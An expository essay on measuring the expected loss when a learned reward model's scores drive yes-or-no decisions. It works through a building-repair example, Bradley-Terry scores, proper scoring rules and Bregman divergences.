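# The expected cost of letting a learned reward model make yes-or-no decisions

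## The decision being delegated and how its loss is counted

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a piece of text or a proposed action. Developers usually fit it to human judgements of which of two outputs is better, so a higher score should mean an output people like more. Reward models became common as a tool for training chatbots, and developers now also use the scores to make yes-or-no decisions. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, study the use of scores to decide which answers stay in a training set. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, describe a chatbot that sends a reply only if the reply scores above a threshold, and otherwise hands the customer to a human agent. Roitman (2026), in a guide for practitioners called *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, includes flagging spam, checking whether a reply is safe to display,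 and deciding whether an AI agent may take a step. A program that passes or fails exam answers by their score makes the same kind of decision.

Each of these arrangements has a principal, the person or body whose interests the decisions should serve. The principal's true utility is the numerical value she would place on an outcome, in the units in which she counts her losses. The delegate acts on a different number, the proxy utility, which usually comes from a reward model. Some difference between the two is normal. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) points out that people routinely hire financial advisers who charge fees that the client would rather not pay, and that the clients are often right to do so. A principal needs to know how much she loses because of the difference, and the expected loss measures this. For each decision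 that the proxy gets wrong by the true utility, the amount she loses on it (the stake) is multiplied by the probability that the decision arises. The expected loss is the sum of these products.

### One repair at many prices

Suppose the owner of a building lets an AI assistant approve repairs. One repair is worth $6,000 to her but $8,000 under the assistant's proxy utility. A contractor will quote a price between $0 and $10,000, with every price in that range equally likely. The assistant approves any quote below $8,000, whereas the owner would approve only quotes below $6,000.

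The owner and the assistant would both accept a quote of $3,000 and both reject one of $9,500, so the proxy's error does no harm at either price. They disagree only on quotes between $6,000 and $8,000, which the assistant accepts and the owner would reject. Accepting a quote of $6,100 costs the owner $100 more than the repair is worth to her, and accepting one of $7,900 costs her $1,900 more. Quotes fall in this range with probability 0.2, and the average overpayment within it is $1,000, so the expected loss is 0.2 × $1,000 = $200 per quote. An assistant that valued the repair at $4,000 would also cost her an expected $200 per quote, by turning down repairs that were worth their price.

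The price here is the threshold, the amount that the value of an option must exceed to earn a yes. The probabilities of the various prices make up the choice distribution. Write v for the true value of the repair, w for its proxy value and t for the threshold. The loss from one decision is then

loss = |v − t| if t lies between v and w, and 0 otherwise.

A flat spread of prices makes the arithmetic easy, but other distributions need a more general formula. In calculating the $200, we also assume that prices are independent of the assistant's errors, which would not be true if the contractor writing the quote knew the $8,000 figure.

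Herrmann and colleagues define the loss for a wider class of decisions. In their model an agent accepts or rejects gambles. Rejecting pays zero, and accepting gamble g pays an amount g(ω) that depends on the state of the world ω. (Buying the repair at price t is a gamble of this kind, with payoff v − t.) For a decision rule D they write

L(D) = Σ π(ω) ∫ |g(ω)| dμ(g),

where the sum runs over states, π(ω) is the principal's probability for each state, μ is the choice distribution, and the integral covers only the gambles that D gets wrong in that state. Accepting a loser and rejecting a winner count alike, dollar for dollar. A plain error rate would hide the amounts: the assistant handles four quotes in five correctly, and it would still do so if each mistake cost the owner $10,000.

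### Whose choice counts as the right one

Under that formula, D errs whenever it accepts a gamble that loses or rejects one that wins, which holds D to the standard of someone who already knows the outcome. A less strict benchmark is the choice the principal would make using her true utility and the information available at the time. She would accept any gamble with a positive expected value.

The gap between the two can be large. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, a box holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and Alice may open it and take what is inside or leave it and get nothing. The average is 2, so she rightly opens it. Someone who knew the contents would leave the −5 alone, and compared with that person Alice loses 5 one time in three, or 1.67 on average. Her delegate Bob learns one value that the box does not hold before he chooses, but he rates opening the box either 4 units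 higher than Alice would or 3 units lower, with equal chance. His expected loss, also measured against hindsight, is 1.75.

If Bob had the same clue but shared Alice's valuations, the same calculation would give him a hindsight loss of 1.33. His odd valuations therefore account for about 0.42 of his actual loss, and the remaining 1.33 comes from facts that neither he nor Alice had. Alice could not have avoided that part of the loss by finding a delegate with better values.

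The informed choice is therefore the benchmark for measuring how much a principal loses because the proxy's preferences differ from hers, with the information held fixed. Hindsight suits a comparison between a person and a delegate who knows more than she does, because it counts the extra knowledge in the delegate's favor. Herrmann and colleagues use it this way when they say that a principal should delegate if the agent's loss is no greater than her own, provided both would face the same choice distribution. Any loss due to facts neither could know is included in both totals, so it cancels when they are compared.

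The $200 loss in the repair example is measured against the informed choice. Suppose the $6,000 is an average, because the repair is equally likely to be worth $4,000 or $8,000. Measured against the best choice in hindsight, the assistant's average loss is $400 per quote. But the owner would also lose an average of $200 by that measure if she decided using her own correct average, so the difference is still $200.

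### How a reward model gets its scores

Reward models usually learn from comparisons rather than from dollar figures like the assistant's $8,000. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) is still a good guide to the method. OpenAI's researchers hired about 40 contractors, showed them between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and asked them to rank the responses. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

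To turn pairs into scores they used what statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response a to a prompt has a score r(a), and that the probability of a person preferring a to b is

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 73 percent, a lead of 2 gives 88 percent, and a lead of 5 gives more than 99 percent. The score difference is the logarithm of the odds that a person will pick a. *Principled Foundations for Preference Optimization* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places the formula within a family of models of random choice that Debreu described in 1958. Training adjusts the parameters of a neural network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual winner.

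The labelers in OpenAI's study agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Reward models trained on some groups of labelers predicted the choices of a held-out group with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups they were trained on. A proxy utility learned this way summarizes the preferences of several people who disagree, and the principal may not be one of them.

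### The missing zero and the missing unit

Such scores are enough to choose between two responses to one prompt, because the choice depends only on the sign of r(a) − r(b). Adding 100 to both scores, or doubling both, does not change the choice.

Deciding whether to accept one response, or one repair at a quoted price, requires comparing its score with a threshold instead of another response's score. The scores therefore need a zero point to distinguish a good option from the least bad of several poor ones. If the threshold is a price, scores and prices also need a common unit. Comparison data determine neither the zero point nor the common unit.

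The Bradley-Terry formula contains only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score fits the data equally well, and whoever trains the model has to choose where zero falls. OpenAI's researchers shifted their scores until the labelers' own demonstration answers averaged 0. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes all the scores sum to zero instead. Both choices are conventions, and a score above zero under either is no evidence that an answer is acceptable. In the repair example, an assistant whose values were all $3,000 too low would rank any two repairs exactly as the owner does. But it would treat the $6,000 repair as worth $3,000 and refuse every quote between those figures, which would cost the owner 0.3 × $1,500 = $450 on average.

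People compare responses to the same prompt, so a reward model's scores can be shifted by a different constant for each prompt, not just by one constant overall, without changing how well they fit the data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested what such shifts do when a reward model filters a pool of answers across many prompts. They scored 1,512 answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4 and kept the top 30 percent. Then they subtracted from each score the average score of other, separately generated answers to the same prompt, and selected again. The subtraction left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but replaced between 23 and 50 percent of the selected answers. For all six of their main reward models, the average rating of the selected answers fell, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

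The drop in ratings is slightly surprising, because it implies that the original offsets held real information about which prompts had good answers, even in the three models that had learned from pairwise preferences alone. Pairwise training does not guarantee that offsets hold this information, and accuracy on pairs does not show whether they do. In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched models with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two sizes, the model without the target was slightly better at picking the winner of a pair (76.1 against 75.3 percent), but the answers it selected across prompts had ratings 0.118 points lower. Each rating came from a single annotator, but the differences held in every matched pair of training runs.

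Rho and Lee give the scores a meaningful zero by letting labelers reject all the responses on offer. The model treats rejection as one more option with its own score. Subtracting that score from a response's score gives the log odds that a labeler would choose the response over rejection, so a response is accepted if the result is above 0. When they applied a threshold of this kind to generated film reviews, it let through 70 percent fewer unacceptable outputs than always taking the best-scoring candidate. The zero moves if a developer rebalances the data so that rejections appear more or less often than they really do. It also reflects what a labeler will tolerate on a given prompt, which doesn't measure the loss from a wrong decision.

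The unit is harder to choose, because one point of a Bradley-Terry score is a fixed amount of log odds. It measures how consistently people choose one response over another, which is a poor guide to how much the choice matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares a response that corrects an obvious spelling error with one that replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone picks the better response in both cases, so the reward model assigns both improvements the same size. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training method that sees only comparisons can always find the model its developer would most prefer, because two developers can agree on the better response to every prompt, and so produce identical comparison data, while disagreeing about which prompts matter more.

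The unit of a reward model's score is arbitrary, and it differs between separately trained models. *RewardVerse* (2026) compares six video reward models whose native ranges differ. After rescaling to 1–5, most of the models' scores still fall in a narrow band or far from the human ratings. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), advises treating such scores as relative rankings unless someone has checked their calibration.

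Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask labelers for dollar amounts. Five labelers stated how much they would pay to get one response instead of the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. A model that learned from these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56 percent less squared error than one that learned only from the choices. Some of that gain may arise only because the first model's scale was fitted to money and the second's was not. The labelers also didn't actually pay the amounts they stated. To make the amounts comparable across labelers, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This does little harm when the aim is to rank models, but setting a repair budget requires converting the amounts back to dollars.

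*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions the idea of a true utility, because a numerical reward may mean nothing beyond its ordering if we can learn about it only through comparisons. The objection seems right for a principal who can only compare outcomes, and an expected loss in dollars would then not measure anything real. But a principal who buys things also has to decide the most she would give up for a repair, and that limit is a number, even if a vague one.

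Asking how much someone would pay to switch from one response to another does not fix the zero point, since Whitfill and Slocum's uniqueness theorem allows a free constant for each prompt. To fix both the zero point and the unit, we can ask how much the owner would pay to have this repair done rather than leave the building as it is. Her answer, $6,000, can be compared directly with a quote.

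## From a distribution of thresholds to an expected loss

The owner in the repair example lost $200 per quote when every price between $0 and $10,000 was equally likely. Real quotes tend to cluster, and the loss depends on where. To allow for any distribution of prices, let x be the true value of an option, y its proxy value, and m(t) the probability density of the threshold t.

Weighting the loss at each disputed threshold, |x − t|, by the density and adding up the results gives the expected loss:

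D(x, y) = ∫ |x − t| m(t) dt, over all thresholds t between x and y.

For the repair, x is 6,000, y is 8,000 and m(t) is 1/10,000. The integral of (t − 6,000)/10,000 from 6,000 to 8,000 is 2,000²/20,000, or $200 again.

The formula holds m fixed while y varies. This is the assumption of independent choices, and all the results below rely on it.

### The loss as the gap between a curve and a line

A second form of the loss comes from comparing what the owner gains when she decides with what she gains when the assistant decides. If she decides, she accepts every quote below x and gains x − t each time. Her expected gain per quote is

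φ(x) = ∫ (x − t) m(t) dt, over all thresholds below x.

With evenly spread prices, φ(x) is x²/20,000, or $1,800 for a repair worth $6,000 to her. If the repair became worth $1 more to her, she would gain an extra $1 on each quote she accepts, so the slope φ′(x) is the probability that a quote falls below x. The slope of that probability is the density m, so φ″ = m. A density is never negative, so φ is convex.

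The assistant accepts every quote below y, and the owner still gains x − t on each of them. That gain equals (y − t) + (x − y). The first part comes to φ(y) on average. The second part is a fixed amount that she collects with probability φ′(y). Altogether she expects φ(y) + φ′(y)(x − y), and her loss from delegating is

D(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − φ′(y)(x − y).

For the assistant with the $8,000 valuation, φ(y) is $3,200 and φ′(y) is 0.8, so the owner expects $3,200 − 0.8 × $2,000 = $1,600. That is $200 less than the $1,800 she would get by deciding for herself.

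Mathematicians call this expression a Bregman divergence. The term φ(y) + φ′(y)(x − y) is the height at x of the line tangent to the curve φ at y. The divergence is the gap at x between the curve and that line. A convex curve never falls below its tangent lines, so the loss is never negative.

Integration by parts confirms that the two forms agree. Campbell-Moore (2024), in *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results*, proves the identity this way. If y is above x, then

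∫ (t − x) φ″(t) dt from x to y = (y − x) φ′(y) − φ(y) + φ(x),

and the right-hand side is the divergence with its terms in a different order. The same steps work if y is below x. This proof uses nothing about φ except its second derivative, so any function with φ″ = m will do. Adding a straight line to φ raises the curve and its tangent equally and leaves the gap alone.

When m is constant between x and y, the loss is ½ m (x − y)². Doubling the error quadruples the loss, because twice as many thresholds lie between x and y and the average loss from a wrong decision at those thresholds also doubles. Small errors therefore cost little. An assistant that overvalued the repair by $500, for example, would cost the owner $12.50 per quote. The same formula is a good approximation for other densities if m changes little between x and y.

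### Forecasts and the decisions behind them

Statisticians first worked out this mathematics for probability forecasts. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) uses an umbrella example to explain the connection. Alice loses 1 if she carries her umbrella in the rain, 2 if she carries it on a dry day, and 4 if the rain catches her without it. She loses at least 1 whenever it rains, so her avoidable losses are 2 for carrying the umbrella needlessly and 3 for getting wet. She should carry it if the probability of rain is above 2/5.

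Suppose the real probability is 0.5, but Alice relies on a forecast of 0.3 and leaves the umbrella at home. Her expected avoidable loss is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, whereas taking the umbrella would have made it 0.5 × 2 = 1. Relying on the forecast therefore added 0.5 to her expected avoidable loss, which is the distance from the real probability to the threshold (0.1) multiplied by the sum of the two avoidable losses (5).

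The same relation holds for any yes-or-no decision about an uncertain event. We can scale the losses so that a false alarm has loss c and a miss has loss 1 − c. If the event has probability p, the expected loss is (1 − p)c from acting and p(1 − c) from not acting. The second minus the first is p − c, so choosing the worse option adds |p − c| to the expected loss. Here p corresponds to the repair's value and c to the price.

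A scoring rule assigns a forecaster who reports probability q for an event a penalty of L₁(q) if the event happens and L₀(q) if it doesn't. The rule is proper if, for any probability p she believes, reporting q = p minimizes her expected penalty, p L₁(q) + (1 − p) L₀(q). It is strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected penalty. Squared error, also called the Brier score, is strictly proper, but absolute error is not even proper. Under absolute error, a forecaster who thinks rain is 70 percent likely expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1, so she does best by reporting that rain is certain.

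Averaging the losses from many yes-or-no decisions always produces a proper score. Someone who acts on her real probability makes the best choice at each threshold, so she also does best on average. It is less obvious that every proper score arises in this way. Savage showed in 1971 that proper scores correspond to convex functions, and Schervish gave the version with thresholds in 1989. Under Schervish's theorem a score is proper exactly when, up to constants, there is a nonnegative weight m such that

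L₀(q) = ∫ t m(t) dt, over thresholds below q, and

L₁(q) = ∫ (1 − t) m(t) dt, over thresholds above q.

If the event doesn't happen, someone acting on q raises a false alarm in every decision with a threshold below q, with a loss of t each time. If the event does happen, they miss it in every decision with a threshold above q. The score adds up the losses from these mistakes.

Campbell-Moore gives a short proof for smooth scores. If reporting p is best, the expected penalty has zero slope at p, so p L₁′(p) + (1 − p) L₀′(p) = 0. Rearranging gives L₀′(p)/p = −L₁′(p)/(1 − p). If m(p) is this common value, then L₀′(p) = p m(p) and L₁′(p) = −(1 − p) m(p), and integrating these gives the two formulas. Schervish's theorem also covers scores that aren't smooth, such as the error rate of a forecaster who says yes above 50 percent, a score that puts all its weight on the threshold ½.

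By the same theorem, the expected extra penalty for reporting q when the real probability is p is D(p, q), the integral from the repair example. In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) use D to define the regret of a decision-maker who doesn't know how reliable her data are. They compare her belief with that of an "Oracle" who does know, averaging over the yes-or-no decisions they might face. They use the average partly because a worst-case analysis of a single decision tends to recommend extreme beliefs, while D leads to moderate ones.

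### Squared error and the Kullback-Leibler divergence

Two choices of m produce the scores that people use most. If m(t) = 1 for every threshold between 0 and 1, then φ(t) = t²/2 and the divergence is

D(x, y) = ½ (x − y)².

A true probability of 0.7 with a proxy of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.02, which is half the squared error. The loss equals the full squared error when m is 2. Levinstein describes a bet with that weight, in which a ticket pays $2 if an event happens and the seller picks a price at random between $0 and $2.

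If m(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), then φ(t) = t ln t + (1 − t) ln(1 − t). Substituting this into the divergence and cancelling terms leaves

D(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)),

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two probabilities. It is also the extra penalty a forecaster should expect under log loss, the score that charges minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. For 0.7 and 0.5 it comes to 0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6, or about 0.082.

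That is four times the loss under even weights, but nearly all of the difference is a matter of scale. The second weight is 4 at t = 0.5 and only about 4.8 at t = 0.7, so in this range it behaves much like an even weight of 4. The two scores part ways near 0 and 1, where 1/(t(1 − t)) grows without limit. (It is not a probability density, because its total is infinite, but the integral between x and y is still finite if both lie strictly between 0 and 1.)

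Near 0 and 1, the loss under the logarithmic weight also depends on which of the two numbers is the true chance. If a building has a 1 percent chance of a fire and the proxy's estimate is 0.1 percent, the loss is about 0.014. If the two numbers are swapped, it is about 0.007. Under even weights, both errors give the same loss.

In both cases, the thresholds in dispute are those between 0.001 and 0.01. For such small t the weight is close to 1/t, so it is heaviest near 0.001. The stake at each threshold is its distance from the true value. If the true value is 0.01, the stakes are largest where the weight is heaviest, and the loss is roughly 0.01 ln 10 − 0.009 = 0.014. If the true value is 0.001, the stakes are smallest there, and the loss is roughly 0.009 − 0.001 ln 10 = 0.007.

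Developers train most reward models with log loss on pairs of responses, so the logarithmic weight is already built into them. The thresholds in that loss are probabilities that a person will prefer one response to the other. A model with a low loss is useful for betting on which response a labeler will pick, often at very long odds. An owner deciding whether to pay $7,000 for a repair faces different thresholds, so a low training loss is only weak evidence that the model will help her decide well.

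### From probabilities to utilities

A probability is an estimate of a quantity that will turn out to be 0 or 1. Campbell-Moore extends the theory to estimates of any number, such as the millimetres of rain next week or the utility of an action. A score for such estimates is proper if a person gets the best expected score by reporting the expected value of the quantity.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved in 2014 that the threshold integral also gives a proper score in this wider setting. Let V be the uncertain quantity and e its expected value. Accepting the option at threshold t gains V − t, which averages e − t. The choice depends only on this average, so the expected extra loss from acting on y instead of e is D(e, y), whatever the rest of V's distribution looks like. This is why the assistant still cost the owner $200 more than her own choices did when the repair was equally likely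 to be worth $4,000 or $8,000.

Campbell-Moore proves the converse for scores that vary smoothly enough (the technical condition is absolute continuity): every strictly proper score for estimates is a threshold integral. The difficult part is showing that a single weight m works for every true value. Take two possible values, k and r, and any t between them. Mix the two values in proportions that make the average t. An honest estimate is then t, so the slope of the expected penalty must be zero there. Writing s_k(t) for the penalty when the true value is k, this condition becomes

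s_k′(t)/(t − k) = s_r′(t)/(t − r).

Both sides equal m(t), so the weight depends on the threshold and not on the true value.

The threshold integral applies to repairs even without this theorem, since its derivation needs only a price and a value. A principal can use the converse to identify which other error measures she can read as decision losses. Average squared error in dollars corresponds to evenly spread prices, but no spread of prices produces average absolute error. For D(x, y) to equal |x − y|, the weight at y would have to be 1/|x − y|, which changes with the true value. So if a developer reports only that a proxy is off by $2,000 on average, the owner can't work out her loss, even if she knows exactly how prices are spread.

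The extension covers only estimates within the range of values that the quantity can take. It also handles only one quantity at a time, so options with several features need a further step. For the same score to work for every quantity, the weight must have a finite total on any bounded interval. The logarithmic weight breaks this condition at 0 and 1, and dollar values have no natural endpoints that correspond to 0 and 1.

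### Choosing the weights

The principal has to choose m, and her choice can matter as much as the size of the proxy's error. Suppose the repair is worth $6,000 to the owner and quotes are uniformly distributed between $7,000 and $8,000. The assistant that values it at $8,000 accepts every quote, while the owner would accept none. She overpays by $1,500 on average, so her expected loss per quote rises from $200 to $1,500. An assistant that valued the repair at $4,000 would refuse every quote, as she would, and cost her nothing.

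| Spread of quotes for a $6,000 repair | Loss per quote if the proxy value is $8,000 | Loss per quote if the proxy value is $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Even from $0 to $10,000 | $200 | $200 |
| From $0 to $10,000, density proportional to t² | $324 | $132 |
| Even from $5,000 to $9,000 | $500 | $125 |
| Even from $7,000 to $8,000 | $1,500 | $0 |

The best source for m is a record of past decisions. An owner who kept her old quotes doesn't need the curve φ. She can add up the distances from x of the quotes that fall between x and y, then divide by the total number of quotes. Suppose her past quotes were $5,500, $6,400, $7,100, $7,900 and $9,200, and the middle three fall between x and y. The assistant would have overpaid by $400, $1,100 and $1,900 on those three, so the average loss is $680 per quote. Five quotes are too few for a reliable estimate, but the same method works with a larger record.

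The weight on each threshold should also reflect the stakes. Levinstein defines m(t) as the probability density of facing a decision with threshold t, times the expected stake of such a decision. In one of his examples, Alice is equally likely to face a decision with threshold 1/2 and stake 1 or a decision with threshold 2/3 and stake 15. The weights are 0.5 and 7.5, so it matters far more that her forecast falls on the right side of 2/3. In the repair example, suppose quotes are spread evenly up to $10,000, but those above $7,000 cover five identical apartments. The disputed quotes below $7,000 contribute $50 to the expected loss and those above contribute 5 × $150 = $750, for a total of $800.

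On Levinstein's account, a score summarizes the decisions a person expects to face, and different propositions can call for different scores. He would use something like the logarithmic weight for the chance that his house burns down, because the difference between 1 percent and 0.01 percent affects how much insurance he buys. But he would not use that weight all the way down to zero, since none of his decisions depend on whether the chance is one in a million or one in ten million. For rain he prefers a weight that is heaviest near 50 percent. A principal who delegates many kinds of purchases can likewise give each kind its own m and add up the losses.

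If records are scarce, she can pick a weight from a family of standard shapes. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, use weights of the form

m(t) = t^(α−1) (1 − t)^(β−1).

Setting α and β both to 1 gives squared error up to a constant factor, and setting both to 0 gives log loss. When both are positive, the average threshold under this weight is α/(α + β), and increasing them in the same proportion concentrates the weight more tightly around that average. The t² row in the table is the case α = 3, β = 1, with prices in units of $10,000 and the weight scaled to total 1, so its average price is $7,500. As α and β grow in the ratio 3 to 1, nearly all the weight lies close to $7,500, and the loss from the $8,000 valuation approaches $1,500.

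Buja and colleagues designed these weights for training models. A model that is too simple to be accurate everywhere can still be accurate near the thresholds that matter if its training loss puts most of its weight there. They expect less benefit for flexible models, which do not have to give up accuracy in one place to gain it in another.

A range is often easier to state than a shape. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*, recommend asking experts for the lowest and highest plausible thresholds and ignoring everything outside them. They object that the Beta weights require an expert to say how spread out her uncertainty is, which people find hard to do. Their method moves any score outside the range to the nearest end of it and then calculates squared error as usual. The same idea works for dollar values. If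 thresholds are evenly spread between a and b, and clip(z) stands for z moved to the nearest point in that range, then integrating |x − t|/(b − a) gives

D(x, y) = [(x − clip(y))² − (x − clip(x))²] / (2(b − a)).

With a range of $7,000 to $8,000, clip(6,000) is 7,000 and clip(8,000) is 8,000. The loss is (2,000² − 1,000²)/2,000, which is $1,500 as before. The preprint's formula for probabilities omits the 2 in the denominator, which doubles the reported loss but doesn't change which model does better. The published version, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2026), comes with a Python package, briertools, that restricts both the Brier score and log loss to a chosen range.

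A score limited to a range is proper but not strictly proper, because it ignores errors that never cross a threshold inside the range. This is harmless if the range is right. But if the owner rules out prices around $9,000 and then gets a quote for that amount, the score will not have penalized a proxy that values the repair at $9,500 instead of $8,000. Putting a small positive weight outside the plausible range reduces this risk with little downside. Choosing the worst possible thresholds would be more cautious, but it gives a bound on the loss rather than an expected loss.

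Many evaluations use a weight that nobody chose. Flores and colleagues had a language model classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of the conferences, used in more than half of the papers. Using accuracy to evaluate yes-or-no decisions amounts to assuming that a false alarm and a miss are always equally bad.

Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, offer a test for whether a metric suits a family of decisions. A metric passes if some fixed weighting of those decisions always ranks predictions in the same order as the metric, including ties. For yes-or-no decisions, log loss, the Brier score and accuracy pass. Expected calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies, fails. Suppose it rains on half the days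 of the year. A forecaster who says 50 percent every day and one who predicts every day correctly both have a calibration error of zero, but only the second helps someone decide when to carry an umbrella.

Schneider and colleagues also call the weights behind the three passing metrics pathological. Their case against log loss is persuasive, because log loss puts unlimited weight on decisions in which one kind of mistake does almost no harm and a fixed policy would do nearly as well as a forecast. Their objection to the Brier score's even weights seems too strong. Even weights are exactly right for an owner whose quotes are evenly spread, and they are a reasonable start for one who knows only the highest and lowest price. They do harm when an owner uses them despite having records that show quotes bunching around $7,500.

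None of the seven metrics that Schneider and colleagues examined passes the test for decisions that pick the k highest-scoring items from a pool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski studied a decision of this kind, a filter that kept the top 30 percent of answers. Whether an answer is kept depends on the scores of all the others, so the cutoff moves when the reward model's errors change. A fixed density m can't describe this cutoff, so calculating the loss with the threshold integral requires a model of how the cutoff moves.

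## Choices between two options with several features

In the repair example the quotes differed only in price, so a single number described the assistant's error. Suppose the owner now asks the assistant to choose between pairs of bids for the same job that differ in both price and length of guarantee. An extra year of guarantee is worth $300 to her, but the assistant acts as though it were worth $800.

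We can describe each choice between bid A and bid B by a list of differences, g. The first entry is how many dollars the owner saves by choosing A, and the second is how many extra years of guarantee A offers. Her weights are w = (1, 300), so A is better for her by w·g, which is each difference times its weight, added up. The assistant's weights are v = (1, 800), and it picks A whenever v·g is positive. Suppose four pairs of bids are equally likely:

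| Dollars saved with A | Extra years with A | True difference w·g | Proxy difference v·g | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −500 | 1 | −$200 | $300 | $200 |
| 400 | −1 | $100 | −$400 | $100 |
| −200 | 1 | $100 | $600 | $0 |
| 900 | −1 | $600 | $100 | $0 |

The assistant chooses wrongly in the first two pairs, and the expected loss is ($200 + $100)/4 = $75 per choice.

### An identity for any number of features

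A general formula comes from comparing every choice with simply taking B. If the owner decides, she gains w·g when it is positive and nothing otherwise, so on average she gains

φ(w) = E[max(0, w·g)].

If the assistant decides, she gains w·g whenever v·g is positive, even if w·g is negative. Her expected loss from delegating is therefore

D(w, v) = E[max(0, w·g)] − E[w·g when v·g > 0],

where the second average counts a zero for every choice in which the assistant takes B. For the four pairs, the first average is $200 and the second is (−$200 + $100 + $600)/4 = $125, which gives $75 again.

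This is a Bregman divergence, as in the case of a single threshold, except that φ is now a surface over all possible weights. For any fixed g, max(0, w·g) is a convex function of w, and an average of convex functions is convex. To find the slope of φ at v, consider a small change in the weights. It changes v·g at the rate g, which matters only if v·g is positive. If exact ties have probability zero, the slope is

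∇φ(v) = E[g when v·g > 0].

Multiplying this by v gives E[v·g when v·g > 0], which is φ(v) itself. So in the divergence

φ(w) − φ(v) − ∇φ(v)·(w − v),

the terms φ(v) and ∇φ(v)·v cancel. What remains is φ(w) − ∇φ(v)·w, the owner's expected loss.

The threshold formula is the special case where A is a repair, B is no repair, and g = (1, −t) for a quote of t. With weights w = (x, 1) and v = (y, 1), w·g is x − t and v·g is y − t. The surface φ then reduces to the earlier curve, and the loss is again the average of |x − t| over the quotes between x and y.

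Doubling all the proxy's weights leaves the loss unchanged because no choice changes, but doubling the true weights doubles the loss because they are used to measure it. The loss also depends on whose values are the true ones. If a year of guarantee were really worth $800 and the assistant valued it at $300, the assistant would still get the same two choices wrong, but the loss would be ($300 + $400)/4 = $175.

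The slope calculation assumes that the probabilities of the various pairs stay fixed while v changes, which is the assumption of independent choices again. A contractor who learns that the assistant will pay up to $800 for a year of guarantee can offer one for $790. The owner loses $490 each time the assistant accepts such an offer, and she couldn't predict this from earlier bids. She could compute the loss for this assistant from the bids it attracts, but φ would then differ from one proxy to the next, and she couldn't use one set of bids to compare proxies.

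Only the Bregman form of the loss requires weights. If the true difference X and the proxy difference Y come from more complicated formulas or a neural network, the loss is still E[max(0, X)] − E[X when Y > 0].

### How often the proxy is wrong and how much it loses

With many features it is hard to list every possible pair. The calculation becomes simple if the true and proxy differences are jointly normal with mean zero. The zero mean suits two bids from the same pool of contractors, since neither has an advantage in advance. Normality is a fair approximation when each difference is the sum of many small, unrelated ones. If ρ is the correlation between w·g and v·g, then

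share of choices that are wrong = arccos(ρ)/π

share of total stakes lost = (1 − ρ)/2.

The total stakes are what the owner would lose by taking the worse option every time.

The derivation of both results starts by dividing each difference by its standard deviation, which changes neither share. The true difference becomes a standard normal variable U, and the proxy difference can be written as ρU + √(1 − ρ²) Z, where Z is another standard normal variable, independent of U. If U and Z are the coordinates of a point on a plane, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The true difference changes sign on the vertical axis, where U = 0. The proxy difference changes sign on another line through the origin, and the angle between the two lines is θ = arccos(ρ).

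The signs disagree in two opposite wedges between these lines. Each wedge spans an angle θ of the full circle's 2π, so the share of wrong choices is 2θ/2π, or arccos(ρ)/π.

At distance r from the origin and angle β from the vertical axis, the stake is r sin β. Integrating sin β from 0 to θ gives 1 − cos θ, or 1 − ρ, for each wedge. The same integral over a quarter of the circle is 1, so the full circle gives 4. The two wedges therefore contain 2(1 − ρ)/4, or (1 − ρ)/2, of the total stakes.

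| Correlation ρ | Wrong choices | Stakes lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 14.4% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 25.3% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 25% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

A coin toss loses half the stakes on average, so a proxy with correlation ρ gives a fraction ρ of the improvement over a coin toss that the owner's own judgment would give.

The share of the stakes lost is smaller than the error rate because the errors are concentrated in choices where little is at stake. The proxy picks the wrong option only when its error outweighs the true difference, which happens most easily when the options are nearly tied. With ρ = 0.9, the proxy is wrong 42 percent of the time when the true difference is a tenth of its standard deviation, 1.9 percent of the time when it is one standard deviation, and about 2 times in 100,000 when it is two. The average wrong choice has about a third as much at stake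 as the average choice.

When the angle θ between the two lines is small, the error rate is θ/π and the share of stakes lost is close to θ²/4. Halving θ halves the number of mistakes and cuts the loss to about a quarter.

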